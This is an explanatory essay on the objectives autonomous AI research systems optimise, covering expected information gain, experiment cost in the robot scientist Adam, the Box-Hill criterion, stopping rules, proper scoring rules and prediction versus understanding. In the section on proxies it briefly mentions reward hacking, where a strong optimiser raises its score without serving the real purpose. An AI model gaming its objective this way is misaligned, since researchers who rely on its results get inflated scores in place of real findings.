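# What an autonomous AI research system should optimise when conducting inquiry

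## What it means to give a research system an objective

An autonomous research system is a computer program, sometimes with a robotic laboratory attached, that does several steps of scientific work without a person deciding each one. Some of these systems mix chemicals and measure the product. Others work entirely in software, writing code, running it and drafting a paper about the outcome. Both kinds must repeatedly choose among far more options than they can try. They usually choose according to an objective, which is a quantity that the designers have built or trained the system to maximise or minimise, such as reaction yield, forecast error or the grade that a reviewer gives a manuscript.

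Researchers have tried to mechanise science since the 1960s. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces this history from DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out molecular structures from mass spectra, through BACON, which found equations to fit tables of numbers, to present systems built on large language models. King writes that most of today's systems still depend on objectives that people define.

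### The loop of inquiry and its four decisions

Empirical research is a cycle. A scientist chooses a question, thinks of hypotheses that would answer it, designs an experiment whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is right, collects the data, revises her belief in each hypothesis, and reports what she now thinks, which usually raises another question. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for machines that complete the whole cycle, and he regards a system that can't as a tool. He considers Adam, a laboratory robot that studied yeast genes, the first AI Scientist.

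An objective can act at four decisions in the loop:

- Which question to pursue. A program could search for contradictions between papers, or for measurements that existing theories predict badly, and rank them by how much would follow from an answer.
- Which experiment to run. Here the system compares what each candidate experiment promises with what it costs in time, materials and risk.
- Which theory to accept. The usual criteria are fit to the data, simplicity and plausibility in the light of earlier knowledge.
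- Which result to report, and how strongly. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, makes this a step of its own, at which the system cuts a claim back to what the evidence supports. A robotic laboratory that hits its synthesis targets has shown that its workflow succeeds under the stated conditions, and it has not thereby found a general mechanism.

Different objectives can call for different experiments. Suppose a robotic laboratory is testing catalysts. If its objective is to find the best catalyst, it should spend most of its runs near the recipes that already look good. If its objective is to map accurately how the recipe affects performance, those runs add little information, and it should test recipes where its model's predictions are least certain. King makes this distinction between Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for finding an optimum when every trial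 is expensive, and active learning, in which the system picks the data that will most improve its model. He cites BATCHIE, an active-learning system for testing drug combinations, which produced useful predictions in a screen with 206 drugs and 16 cell lines after observing about 4% of the possible experiments. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, likewise hold that improving a property, mapping a response and telling hypotheses apart each need their own rule for selecting experiments.

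### Measuring a change of belief

Several proposed objectives measure how much beliefs change. Suppose a chemist has two hypotheses about an enzyme reaction. Either its rate levels off as she adds more of the starting material, or it keeps climbing. She thinks they are equally likely, so her prior, the probabilities she starts with, is 50/50. She runs the reaction at a high concentration and gets a result that is nine times as probable if the rate levels off. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. Her posterior, the updated probabilities, is 90/10 in favour of the rate levelling off.

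Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. To compute it, multiply each probability by its base-2 logarithm, add up the products and change the sign. The unit is the bit, and an even choice between two options has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. After the experiment the chemist's entropy is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so her uncertainty has fallen by 0.53 bits.

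The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior lies from the prior. For each hypothesis, divide the new probability by the old one, take the logarithm, weight it by the new probability, and add up the results:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The two figures agree here because the chemist started from an even split. Suppose a later result swung her from 90/10 to 10/90. Her entropy would stay at 0.47 bits, while the divergence would be about 2.5 bits. She would be exactly as uncertain as before, even though she had changed her mind almost completely. The result would score zero under an objective based on lost uncertainty and very high under one based on divergence. At the planning stage, however, the two measures are equal when averaged over all the results an experiment might produce, each weighted by the probability the chemist gives it.

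### One system, several objectives

Expected information gain is how much an experiment would reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses, averaged over its possible results. Predictive accuracy is how well a model forecasts new observations. Model evidence is the probability a model assigns to the data already collected, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters.

A single system can use all of these at once. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that learns scientific models from few experiments. In its chemistry task, the program must find the law that gives a reaction's speed from seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and four concentrations. It begins with three measurements and may choose 22 more. It searches for the experiment on which its candidate laws disagree most, which approximates expected information gain. It weights the laws using an approximation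 to model evidence. When even the best law predicts badly, the program requests new candidates from a large language model. In one run this happened at steps 6 and 15, and a law from the later batch cut the error sharply. Murphy grades the whole program on its forecasts of experiments it never ran. The program has no objective for choosing a question, because the benchmark supplies the question, and none for writing up results.

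*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, 2025) similarly scores experiments and theories separately, across ten simulated environments. It grades an agent's experiments by expected information gain, and the agent's theories by how well its explanation helps a second agent make predictions.

Separate scores help engineers find which part of the system to repair. A single score falls both when a robot dispenses the wrong volume and when a planner picks a useless experiment, so engineers cannot tell from it which one to fix. Xu and colleagues add that a system tuned on a single score can get faster without its claims becoming better supported.

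### Why the objective is nearly always a proxy

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people want. Murphy's stated goal is accurate forecasts of new experiments, but his program has no access to those experiments while it plans. It instead maximises disagreement among its candidate laws, which he calls a "surrogate". Forecast accuracy is itself a proxy if the goal is to find the true mechanism. Murphy does not grade the program on recovering a unique mechanism, because models with different hidden parts can make similar predictions about every intervention.

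It is hard to see how an objective for science could avoid this. A scientist wants a theory that is true, deep or useful, but no instrument measures truth or depth, so the system can only compute things that tend to accompany them. Information gain, for instance, is relative to the hypothesis space, the set of explanations the system can consider. If every explanation in that set is false, which statisticians call misspecification, experiments will still shift probability from one to another. Entropy can still fall, and the system can end up nearly certain of a wrong theory. King warns that rescaling the probabilities of several bad models so that they sum to one can conceal the need for a new hypothesis. The error trigger in Murphy's program guards against this. The gap between the objective and the goal is narrower where the goal is itself a number, such as a reaction yield, or where a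 proof checker can verify the output, although a proof checker can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

Optimising a proxy can also be very useful. In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) discuss AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The original folding problem was to explain how the chain moves from its unfolded state into its working shape. AlphaFold2's designers set out to predict only the final shape, a problem for which they had plenty of data. The average error fell from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres, precise enough for biologists to use. However, this did not produce a model of folding itself, which could predict, for example, how a new mutation affects the final structure.

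The gap between an objective and its purpose probably widens as aims become broader. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) says that the objectives scientists specify for grand challenges "may only be imperfect proxies", and therefore introduces SAGA, a system that automates the design of the objective. A strong optimiser may also exploit any such gap by raising its score without serving the purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

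### Three ways to test an objective

One test is to build a simulated world whose laws the experimenters know, hide those laws from the system and compare them with what it finds. Murphy gives three examples from the chemistry task, each after 15 measurements, with an error of 0.05 as the pass mark. On a standard law in which the rate levels off, the program returned the correct form, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because Murphy had seeded the search with nine textbook mechanisms. On a law that also involved an inhibitor and temperature, it returned the true formula multiplied by three extra factors, but still passed with an error of 0.033. Its forecasts were good enough, and only someone who knew the true law could tell that the formula was wrong. On a third law, in which the rate keeps rising as a power of the concentration, it settled on a levelling-off curve and failed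 with an error of 0.115. Such tests are limited because simulated worlds are tidy. King adds that when a system rediscovers a known law, the law may have been in its training data.

Another test is to remove or replace one part of the system and rerun it with everything else unchanged. Murphy did this with a simulated neuron whose ion channels open and close partly at random. He gave four versions of the program the same candidate models and experimental record. Two versions modelled the randomness and two ignored it, and within each pair he varied the method of estimating model evidence. The versions that modelled the randomness did much better with either method. On one neuron, the error was 0.38 for one version and 7.41 for another, but those two differed in both respects, so comparing them alone could not have shown which difference was responsible. He also compared the experiments the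 program chose in the chemistry task with randomly chosen ones, and reports some evidence that the program's choices did better. This kind of test can show whether a component helps on a given task by an already accepted measure, but not whether that measure is the right one.

Nobody knows the answer to an open question, so researchers ask outside experts whether the output is correct, new and worth having. Experts are slow and may disagree, and fluent writing can impress them. The choice of what to show them also matters. Li points out that published reports of experts working with GPT-5 describe curated examples, not systematic samples. King does not accept review by another language model as a replacement for expert review. He wants evaluators to record the question and every human contribution before the result is known, then check the claim by independent experiment or formal proof.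 For explanations, he prefers to test whether scientists who have studied the machine's explanation can solve problems they could not solve before.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

All of these tests apply only once somebody has posed a question, and Battleday and Gershman build their argument on that fact. They distinguish the hard problem, which is coming up with a problem to solve, from the easy problem, which begins once a scientist has specified a function to optimise: the inputs, the outputs and a way of comparing the outputs with the truth. The easy problem may still require formidable engineering, but the criterion for success is clear from the start.

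Their clearest illustration is the discovery of oxygen. In 1986 Donald Rose and Pat Langley published STAHLp, a program that reconstructs this discovery from two eighteenth-century beliefs about mercury and its oxide. The beliefs contradict each other, and the program repairs the contradiction by adding oxygen to one of them. Its objective is a consistent set of equations in which no reaction has something on one side and nothing on the other. But chemists of the time widely believed that substances could dissipate to nothing, and those on the European continent did not think that air combined chemically with other substances. Lavoisier had to change both assumptions before balanced equations could serve as a standard, so the programmers took their objective from the discovery that the program was meant to reproduce.

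Herbert Simon, who with Langley pioneered programs of this kind, thought that scientific reasoning was ordinary problem solving applied to unusual problems. If he was right, finding a good question might be another search with its own objective. Battleday and Gershman reply that this search would still need a goal from somewhere. They grant that science has a high-level objective, which is to account for more data with its theories. But that objective doesn't determine which phenomena a theory should cover or which constraints it should satisfy, and scientists decide these partly by taste and usefulness. The argument is convincing for programs whose designers fixed the goal in advance. It does not prove that no program could set a good goal, and they limit their claim to the algorithms of 2024. Two years later, King still finds that systems rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems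 are important.

The distinction matters more as people delegate more of the research process. At level 3 of King's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, people still specify the objective and the permitted actions, while the machine runs the experiments and updates its model. If the proxy is poor, the person who chose the question has a fair chance of noticing that the answers are useless. At level 5 the machine would also choose the questions, which would remove that check unless someone deliberately restored it. King thinks a machine can estimate how much an answer would reduce scientific uncertainty or open up further experiments, but he denies that it can determine on its own which human needs should come first.

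## The robot scientist Adam: choosing experiments by information and cost

King led the team that built Adam, a robot that identified the functions of genes in baker's yeast. He describes how Adam stored its background knowledge and rival hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments for which the hypotheses predicted different results, ran them with its own robotic equipment, and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. Adam selected experiments based on both what they would reveal and what they would cost.

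### From a missing gene to a growth test

Yeast makes its amino acids through chains of chemical reactions, each driven by an enzyme that is encoded by a gene. Biologists sometimes know that yeast must contain a certain enzyme without knowing which gene codes for it. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, a paper by Adam's builders describing the machine, calls this a "locally orphan enzyme". Adam's job was to find the genes that code for these enzymes. People had therefore chosen the type of question Adam would pursue, and the specific questions came from gaps in what was known about yeast metabolism.

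Adam drew its hypotheses from a logical model of yeast metabolism, a public database of genes and enzymes, and standard programs that search for similar gene sequences. If a gene codes for an enzyme in another species and yeast has a closely similar gene, the yeast gene becomes a candidate for coding the same enzyme. Reasoning from something unexplained to a hypothesis that would explain it is called abduction.

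The tests were growth experiments on mutant yeast. Suppose a strain lacks one gene and can't make an amino acid it needs. One hypothesis puts the missing gene at the second step of a five-step chain, and another puts it at the fourth. If the robot feeds the strain the product of the third step, the strain should grow under the first hypothesis, because the later steps are intact, but not under the second. Feeding it the finished amino acid would restore growth under both, so that experiment could not distinguish them. A program with a logical model of the pathway can work out such predictions for every hypothesis and every growth medium.

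Adam's hardware included a freezer, three incubators, three liquid handlers and three robotic arms. According to *Representation of research hypotheses*, it could start about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day. Even at that rate, the choice of experiment mattered, because the number of possible combinations of yeast strain and medium grows quickly.

### What the selection rule saved

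King's team tested the selection rule on an earlier robot system before commissioning Adam at the end of 2005. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (*Nature*, 2004) reports those experiments. The task was to match genes to reactions and so rediscover part of the known pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids.

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes how the robot worked on eight mutant strains, preparing experiments for four while the other four incubated. Trying every experiment would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations had indicated that five rounds, or ten days, would be enough to solve most of the strains, so the team set that as the limit. They compared the intelligent strategy with a random one and one that always ran the cheapest experiment available.

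Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison summarise the intelligent strategy: work out what each hypothesis predicts for a trial, estimate the expected cost of experimentation if the robot runs it, and run the trial with the lowest estimate. That cost includes the experiments that will still be necessary afterwards:

expected cost of a trial = its price + p(growth) × cost to come after growth + p(no growth) × cost to come after no growth.

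Calculating the future cost exactly would require considering every possible sequence of later trials. The team approximated it as the average price of the remaining trials multiplied by, roughly, the entropy of the hypotheses that would be left. Entropy in bits is a fair guide to how many yes-or-no tests are still needed, so an expensive trial could be chosen if it removed enough uncertainty.

The intelligent strategy cost a third as much as cheapest-first selection and a hundredth as much as random selection, and it was competitive with human performance. The threefold saving is more informative, since random selection ignores prices and is easy to beat when some chemicals are expensive. The test also favoured the method, because the pathway was already known and the candidate hypotheses included the right answers.

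In 2009 the team reported in *Science* that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, whose genes were not in its database. Its growth measurements supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. Growth is indirect evidence, because deleting a gene can slow a cell for many reasons, so the researchers tested three of the genes more directly by hand. Adam had linked all three to a single enzyme in lysine production. The researchers purified the proteins from these genes and confirmed in laboratory assays that they catalyse the reaction. They also found strong published evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses, so some of the enzymes were orphans only because Adam's database was incomplete.

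### Lindley's measure

Adam's rule used entropy as an estimate of future spending. The British statistician Dennis Lindley had proposed in 1956 that the expected fall in entropy could itself be the measure of an experiment. Write H for entropy, h for a hypothesis and y for a possible result. The expected information gain of an experiment is

EIG = H(hypotheses) − Σ p(y) × H(hypotheses after seeing y),

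where the sum runs over all possible results.

The same quantity has another form:

EIG = H(result) − Σ p(h) × H(result if h is true).

The two are equal because each works out as the entropy of the hypotheses plus the entropy of the result, minus the entropy of the pair. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between hypothesis and result. The second form is often easier to compute, and it shows why an uncertain result isn't enough to make an experiment worth running. The researcher should be unsure what will happen, while each hypothesis should make a firm prediction. The formula subtracts any uncertainty that remains when the hypothesis is known, because that uncertainty is noise.

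Suppose four hypotheses, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. Four tests are available:

| Test | Entropy of the result | Entropy of the result when the hypothesis is known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test, A or B against C or D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean test, A against the other three | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A or B against C or D, wrong 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
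| Toss of a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first test always leaves two equally likely hypotheses, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The second identifies the correct hypothesis a quarter of the time. Otherwise it leaves three hypotheses and 1.58 bits, so the average remainder is 1.19 bits and the gain is 0.81. After the noisy test the probabilities are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, leaving 1.47 bits. The coin toss is as uncertain as a two-way result can be, but the odds are the same under every hypothesis, so a system that looked for unpredictable results could keep tossing the coin without learning which hypothesis is correct.

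### Adding prices

Suppose the clean even split costs 10 units, the test for A 5, the noisy test 2 and the coin toss 0.1. The gain per unit of cost is then 0.10 bits for the clean split, 0.16 for the test for A and 0.27 for the noisy test, which reverses their ranking by information alone. Choosing the cheapest test first would mean starting with the coin toss, which provides no information.

The scores also change after every result. Suppose the system runs the noisy test and the result favours A and B. Repeating that test would add only 0.21 bits, or 0.11 bits per unit of cost. The test for A would now yield 0.99 bits, or 0.20 bits per unit of cost. It has become more informative because A now has a probability of 45%, close to an even split.

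The 2004 rule was based on total cost rather than bits per unit of cost. If the system must identify the true hypothesis with certainty, and tests for B, C and D also cost 5 each, two clean even splits on different pairs always identify it, at a total cost of 20. Testing the hypotheses one at a time takes 2.25 tests on average, which cost 11.25. Running the noisy test first and then checking the hypotheses in order of probability takes an average of 1.65 further tests, for a total cost of 10.25. The two even splits are the most expensive of these three plans, even though an even split is the most informative single test.

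*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes Adam's aim in the same terms, as minimising the total cost of identifying the genes for all the orphan enzymes in the pathway. That aim is well defined when the inquiry has a clear end point. Lindley's measure also applies to experiments that will never bring certainty, but it does not set how much money a bit of information is worth.

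### Bernardo's justification

Decision theory offers a reason to value information, measured in bits. In this theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. The statistician José Bernardo showed in 1979 that expected information gain can be an expected utility if the action is reporting what one believes.

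Suppose a scientist states a probability for each hypothesis and receives a score when the truth is known. Bernardo put two main conditions on the score. She should expect to do best by stating the probabilities she really holds, and her score should depend only on the probability she gave to the true hypothesis. With three or more hypotheses, the only smooth scores that meet both conditions are logarithmic scores, which equal a positive constant times the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true hypothesis, plus a term that her report cannot affect.

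In the example, she starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/4, so her score is log₂(1/4) = −2 whichever is true. After the clean even split, she gives the true hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and scores −1, so the experiment's information gain is 1. The noisy test raises her expected score to −1.47, a gain of 0.53. For any experiment, Lindley's measure is the expected improvement in the logarithmic score.

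The second condition is the questionable one. If the hypotheses are values of a boiling point, and two scientists give the true value the same probability, the one who put her remaining probability one degree away has done better than the one who put it fifty degrees away, but the logarithmic score rates them equally. Other scores also reward honesty, and some, such as the quadratic score, take account of the probabilities given to false hypotheses and so lead to a different measure of what an experiment is worth. Bernardo's argument therefore justifies information gain for someone who wants to put as much probability as possible on the truth and doesn't care about near misses. Adam's task fits that description quite well, because one wrong gene is no closer to the truth than another.

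### When a bit is worth nothing

Most people who pay for research want to act on the answer. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action after seeing a result, averaged over the possible results, minus the expected payoff of the best action now.

Suppose a brewery must choose between two yeast strains. The first earns 100 if A or B is true and nothing otherwise, and the second earns 100 if C or D is true and nothing otherwise. Without a test, either strain has an expected payoff of 50. A clean test that distinguishes A or B from C or D raises this to 100, so the test is worth 50. A clean test that distinguishes A or C from B or D also yields 1 bit, but it is worth nothing because each strain still has an even chance of earning 100. The noisy version of the first test yields only about half a bit but is worth 40.

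The same gap can appear inside a research plan. In the example with prices, a second run of the noisy test would add 0.21 bits at a cost of 2. But if the first result favoured A and B, the sensible next step is to test A, and a second result wouldn't make any other step better. If it confirmed the first, A and B would still be the most likely. If it contradicted the first, all four would be equally likely, so A would be as good a place to start as any. The system would therefore pay for the second run without reducing its later spending.

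Information gain is a reasonable objective when nobody knows how people will use the knowledge, which is the usual situation in basic research. However, it counts every distinction that the designers happened to write into the hypothesis space. If they divided hypothesis A into a hundred variants with the same practical consequences, the system could gain up to 6.6 more bits by working out which variant holds when A is true. When the decision is known, the value of information is a better guide, but someone has to specify the payoffs, which is often harder than listing hypotheses.

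In a physical laboratory, a robot may perform a different experiment from the one the planner specified. Xu and colleagues therefore treat diagnosis, such as checking whether an instrument has drifted, as a separate action. They account for the resources it uses, which the simple formulas leave out, including any sample it uses up or alters. A diagnostic check may be worthwhile even if it gives no direct evidence about any hypothesis, because it makes later results more reliable.

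### Language models that ask better questions

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, measured the gap between acquiring information and using it. In their two-player adaptation of the board game Battleship, the captain sees a partly hidden 8×8 grid and may either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who sees the whole grid. A game allows 15 questions and 40 shots.

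Because the partner sometimes makes mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10% error rate. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and ε is the error rate, the gain from a question is

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H is the entropy of a two-way outcome. The best possible question has p = ½ and yields 0.531 bits, the same as the noisy test above. To estimate p, their program samples boards consistent with the game so far and counts how many would give a yes.

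They then had language models propose up to ten questions at a time and selected the one with the highest score. This raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, to as much as 94.2% of the maximum. The share of questions that could reveal nothing fell from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, and from 14.6% to 1.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Grand and colleagues graded the two models' play with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. Better questions raised the models' scores by only 0.021 to 0.026, probably because the models did not turn the answers into good shots. When the researchers also calculated the best square to fire at, and when to fire instead of asking, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, above the 0.716 that GPT-5 achieved unaided.

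This was a favourable setting for Bayesian methods, since a programmer can write down the rules that generate every possible board. Most scientific questions have no such generator. The finding is still relevant to any system that selects experiments by information gain and then leaves interpretation to a component that can't use the results.

### The Box-Hill criterion

Expected information gain can be slow to compute, because the system has to average over every result an experiment might give. In 1967 George Box and William Hill proposed a simpler score for telling models apart. For each pair of models, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is computed in both directions and multiplied by the current probabilities of the two models. The score is the sum over all pairs. An experiment scores well if models that are still plausible make very different predictions for it.

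Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, examines the case in which every prediction has the same bell-shaped noise with variance σ². The criterion then reduces to

Box-Hill score = Σ p₁p₂(m₁ − m₂)² / σ²,

where the sum runs over pairs of models, p is a model's probability and m its predicted measurement. Apart from the division by σ², this is the variance of the models' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. It is close kin to the disagreement between candidate laws that Murphy's program maximises.

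Guo works through an example with three models, which have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predict 0.15, 0.75 and 0.40. The difference between the first two models contributes 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.054 to a total variance of 0.0676, or about 80%. An engineer can therefore see which models the system is running the experiment to distinguish. The score is also fast to compute. With 100 models and 200 possible experiments, Guo's program scored the whole list in about 10 microseconds, against 58 milliseconds for expected information gain. The difference in speed matters little in a yeast laboratory, where a round takes two days, and more in a system that runs thousands of quick computer experiments.

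The two measures rank experiments alike when predictions differ by much less than the noise, but diverge when the differences are large. If two equally likely models make predictions four standard deviations of noise apart, one measurement yields about 0.91 bits. Doubling the separation to eight standard deviations raises the yield to almost exactly 1 bit, the most there is to learn, but quadruples the Box-Hill score. With several models, the Box-Hill score can therefore favour an experiment that separates one pair far more than necessary over one that separates all of them well enough.

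Guo tested this kind of selection on problems in machine learning, where a program's accuracy may improve for a reason nobody has identified. One test used a classifier of handwritten digits with six possible hidden mechanisms, which differed in how far the classifier relied on the digit itself and on two planted shortcuts. Seven interventions could expose the mechanism. After one intervention, selection by expected information gain identified the mechanism in 93.3% of cases, selection by Guo's score in 88.7%, and random selection in 82.9%. The first two methods both reached 100% after two interventions. Choosing the intervention with the highest expected benchmark accuracy identified the mechanism in only 62.0% of cases after one intervention, although this policy updated the probabilities of the mechanisms in the same way. An AI system that always runs the experiment likely to produce the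 best result may therefore be slow to learn what causes that result.

In a separate simulation with five candidate mechanisms and four experiments, Guo gave the planner inaccurate forecasts of what each mechanism would produce. With moderate errors, the planner found the true mechanism 94.3% of the time using his score and 94.1% using expected information gain, which is not a statistically significant difference. Random selection found it 75.3% of the time. With errors twice as large, all the planned strategies dropped to about 65%. Unequal noise also makes the shortcut less accurate. When noise varied strongly between mechanisms and experiments, his score agreed with the full Box-Hill criterion on the best experiment only 25.7% of the time. The true mechanism was always among the candidates, so these tests don't show how the scores perform when it is missing.

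### Knowing when to stop

Expected information gain is never negative, so a system with no other objective always has a reason to run another experiment. Weighing the value of the information against the price of the experiment gives the system a rule for when to stop. Suppose a bit is judged to be worth 4 units. In the four-hypothesis example, the noisy test is worth 2.1 and costs 2, so the system runs it. The test for A is then the best value remaining, but it is worth just under 4 and costs 5, so the system stops with two hypotheses at 45% and two at 5%. This rule looks only one step ahead, so it may stop too early when two experiments would be useful together but neither is worth its price alone. Planning over longer sequences quickly becomes intractable, which is why Grand and colleagues also look only one step ahead.

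A system may also need to stop because all its hypotheses are wrong. Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, point out that standard Bayesian design assumes one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, and that the classical criteria for comparing models assume at least one of the models compared is correct. Their program, CARTOGRAPH, makes three separate decisions. It selects the next experiment, declares the question resolved when the experiments have covered every point on which the models differ, and endorses no model when even the best one fits badly.

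CARTOGRAPH tracks which combinations of the models' disputed terms remain undetermined by the experiments so far, and picks the experiment that would most reduce the variance of its estimates of those combinations. Shah and Kartik tested it on simulated systems with 2 to 16 mechanisms, running 144 trials at each size and counting how often it found the best available next experiment. With eight mechanisms it did so in 65% of trials, compared with 63% for expected information gain, 18% for the Box-Hill criterion and about 2% for simply using the size of the models' disagreement. With two mechanisms all four methods scored 43% or 44%, and with four mechanisms none did better than 10%. The elaborate rules seem to help only when there are many mechanisms to disentangle. CARTOGRAPH's advantage over information gain is mainly speed, since their scores were never more than two percentage points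 apart.

The refusal test used models of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Shah and Kartik generated data from three mechanisms that no model in the program's library could represent, such as an elimination process that saturates at high doses. In each case CARTOGRAPH at first identified one of its models as correct. As results accumulated, the misfit rose past a preset limit of 0.25, and the program withdrew the identification. In a control case where the library contained the right kind of model, the misfit stayed at 0.134 and the identification stood. The uncertainty of the best model's predictions, a more familiar warning sign, stayed low in all four cases, so it did not reveal the three wrong models.

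The result depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.30, one of the three wrong identifications survived, and with a limit of 0.35, all three did. Someone has to calibrate the limit on cases where the right model is known, which is difficult in a new field.

Shah and Kartik also applied the misfit check to 40 claims of successful synthesis from A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory. Manual reanalysis had confirmed 36 of them and found four inconclusive. The check flagged all four, which a standard measure of fit to the X-ray data had missed. It also flagged four of the confirmed claims, so half of its warnings were false alarms. That may be acceptable when a warning only requires a chemist to take a second look, but the sample is small, and Shah and Kartik had calibrated the check on the same confirmed claims.

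## Scoring a research system on its predictions

CARTOGRAPH withdraws its support from a theory that fits the data badly. King and Hector Zenil would give prediction a much larger role. In *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science*, an essay in a 2023 OECD book, they write that the fundamental goal of science is to build models that predict what will happen in the real world. They conclude that success at predicting experiments is a "natural objective function" for AI systems in science.

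### The case for prediction

King and Zenil give the proposal only two sentences, but the case for it is easy to make. Predictive accuracy is measurable. A program predicts the result of an experiment, a laboratory runs it, and anyone can compute the difference. Measuring accuracy also lets us compare theories that share no concepts. An astronomer can use Ptolemy's circles, Newton's laws and a neural network to predict the position of Mars on a given date, then rank them by accuracy without deciding whether forces exist.

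A prediction score is also hard to influence with good writing, which may win over a reviewer but doesn't change an instrument's reading. King and Zenil write that nature, unlike the people an AI system meets in business or war, does not try to fool the researcher.

Their essay also gives reasons for doubt. They hold that science has no universally accepted criteria for the originality or relevance of a discovery, and a forecast score doesn't supply any. They think a machine capable of Nobel-level work would have to choose its research goals strategically, form exciting hypotheses outside a restricted area, invent new kinds of experiment, and describe a significant discovery in terms scientists can understand. A system could forecast very well without doing any of these things.

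### A score that rewards honest forecasts

Scientific forecasts are often probabilities, and a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was right or wrong. A scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Bernardo required the rule to be proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

His logarithmic score, applied here to outcomes instead of hypotheses, is proper. Suppose a reaction succeeds 70% of the time. With natural logarithms, which change the unit but not the ranking, the average scores of two forecasts are

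forecast of 0.7: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61

forecast of 0.9: 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.76.

Scores closer to zero are better, so the honest forecaster does better on average. The overconfident forecaster gains a little on each success but loses much more on each failure. She would score better, at −0.69, by forecasting 0.5 every time. The gap of 0.15 between the honest and overconfident average scores is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the exaggerated ones. This divergence is positive whenever the two differ, so no other forecast can beat the honest one on average.

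Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, and her score is the probability she gave to what happened. She expects to score 0.58 on average if she forecasts 0.7, 0.66 if she forecasts 0.9, and 0.70 if she claims certainty. Counting correct calls is no better, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. A research system trained on either rule has no incentive to express doubt accurately. A proper score can therefore help the system decide how strongly to report a result, as well as which theory to accept.

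A forecaster who knows only that this reaction succeeds 70% of the time can average a logarithmic score of at best −0.61, while a perfectly predictable reaction allows a score of zero. A raw score therefore depends on both how good a theory is and how noisy its subject is, so comparisons between theories are fair only on the same data. If a model forecasts each observation from the ones before it, its logarithmic scores add up to the logarithm of its model evidence.

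### Same conditions, new conditions and interventions

"Predicts well" can mean different things. Suppose a program learns to predict a reaction's speed from a factory's records. The operators always put the fresh catalyst into the hottest vessels. The fresh catalyst causes the faster reactions, but the program attributes them to temperature.

The program will do well on further batches from the same factory, because heat and fresh catalyst still go together there. Its forecasts will be worse at a second factory, where the operators fill the vessels in no particular order. It will also fail when an engineer asks what would happen if she heated a vessel and left the old catalyst in. Her question is about an intervention, so the program needs a model of what causes the speed, not just what accompanies it.

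A common test in machine learning is to set aside a random part of one dataset and score a program's forecasts for it. This is like forecasting further batches from the first factory, and a high score is weak evidence that the program could answer the engineer's question. Murphy's test is more demanding because his program forecasts experiments in which someone sets all seven inputs.

### The oracle

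One philosophical objection applies even to a system that predicts perfectly. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that is never wrong about how a particle physics experiment will turn out, what a chemical reaction will produce or what a protein does. They think it would revolutionise science and technology but would not satisfy scientists, who also want to understand how it arrived at its predictions.

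To explain what is missing, they draw on the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside it. Someone who had only the oracle's answer would know the pressure precisely but couldn't guess what would happen in a different can.

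Krenn's programs design quantum optics experiments that no physicist had found, and his team usually needs weeks to work out why a design succeeds. De Regt's work led the team to build Theseus, a program that represents each design as a graph and removes everything unnecessary. When Theseus solved one problem about entangling qubits, the physicists saw at once why the solution worked, and this understanding let them extend it to more complex quantum systems without a new search.

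The oracle shows that scientists want more than predictions, but accuracy may still be a good objective for a machine. Physicists who owned such an oracle could question it millions of times and look for a simple theory that reproduced its answers, though they would still have to decide what to ask. Accuracy also has no obvious replacement. Krenn and Champion concede that the condition "without performing exact calculations" is hard to apply to an algorithm. They have turned it into a test of whether a machine can teach what it has learned, but that test does not scale.

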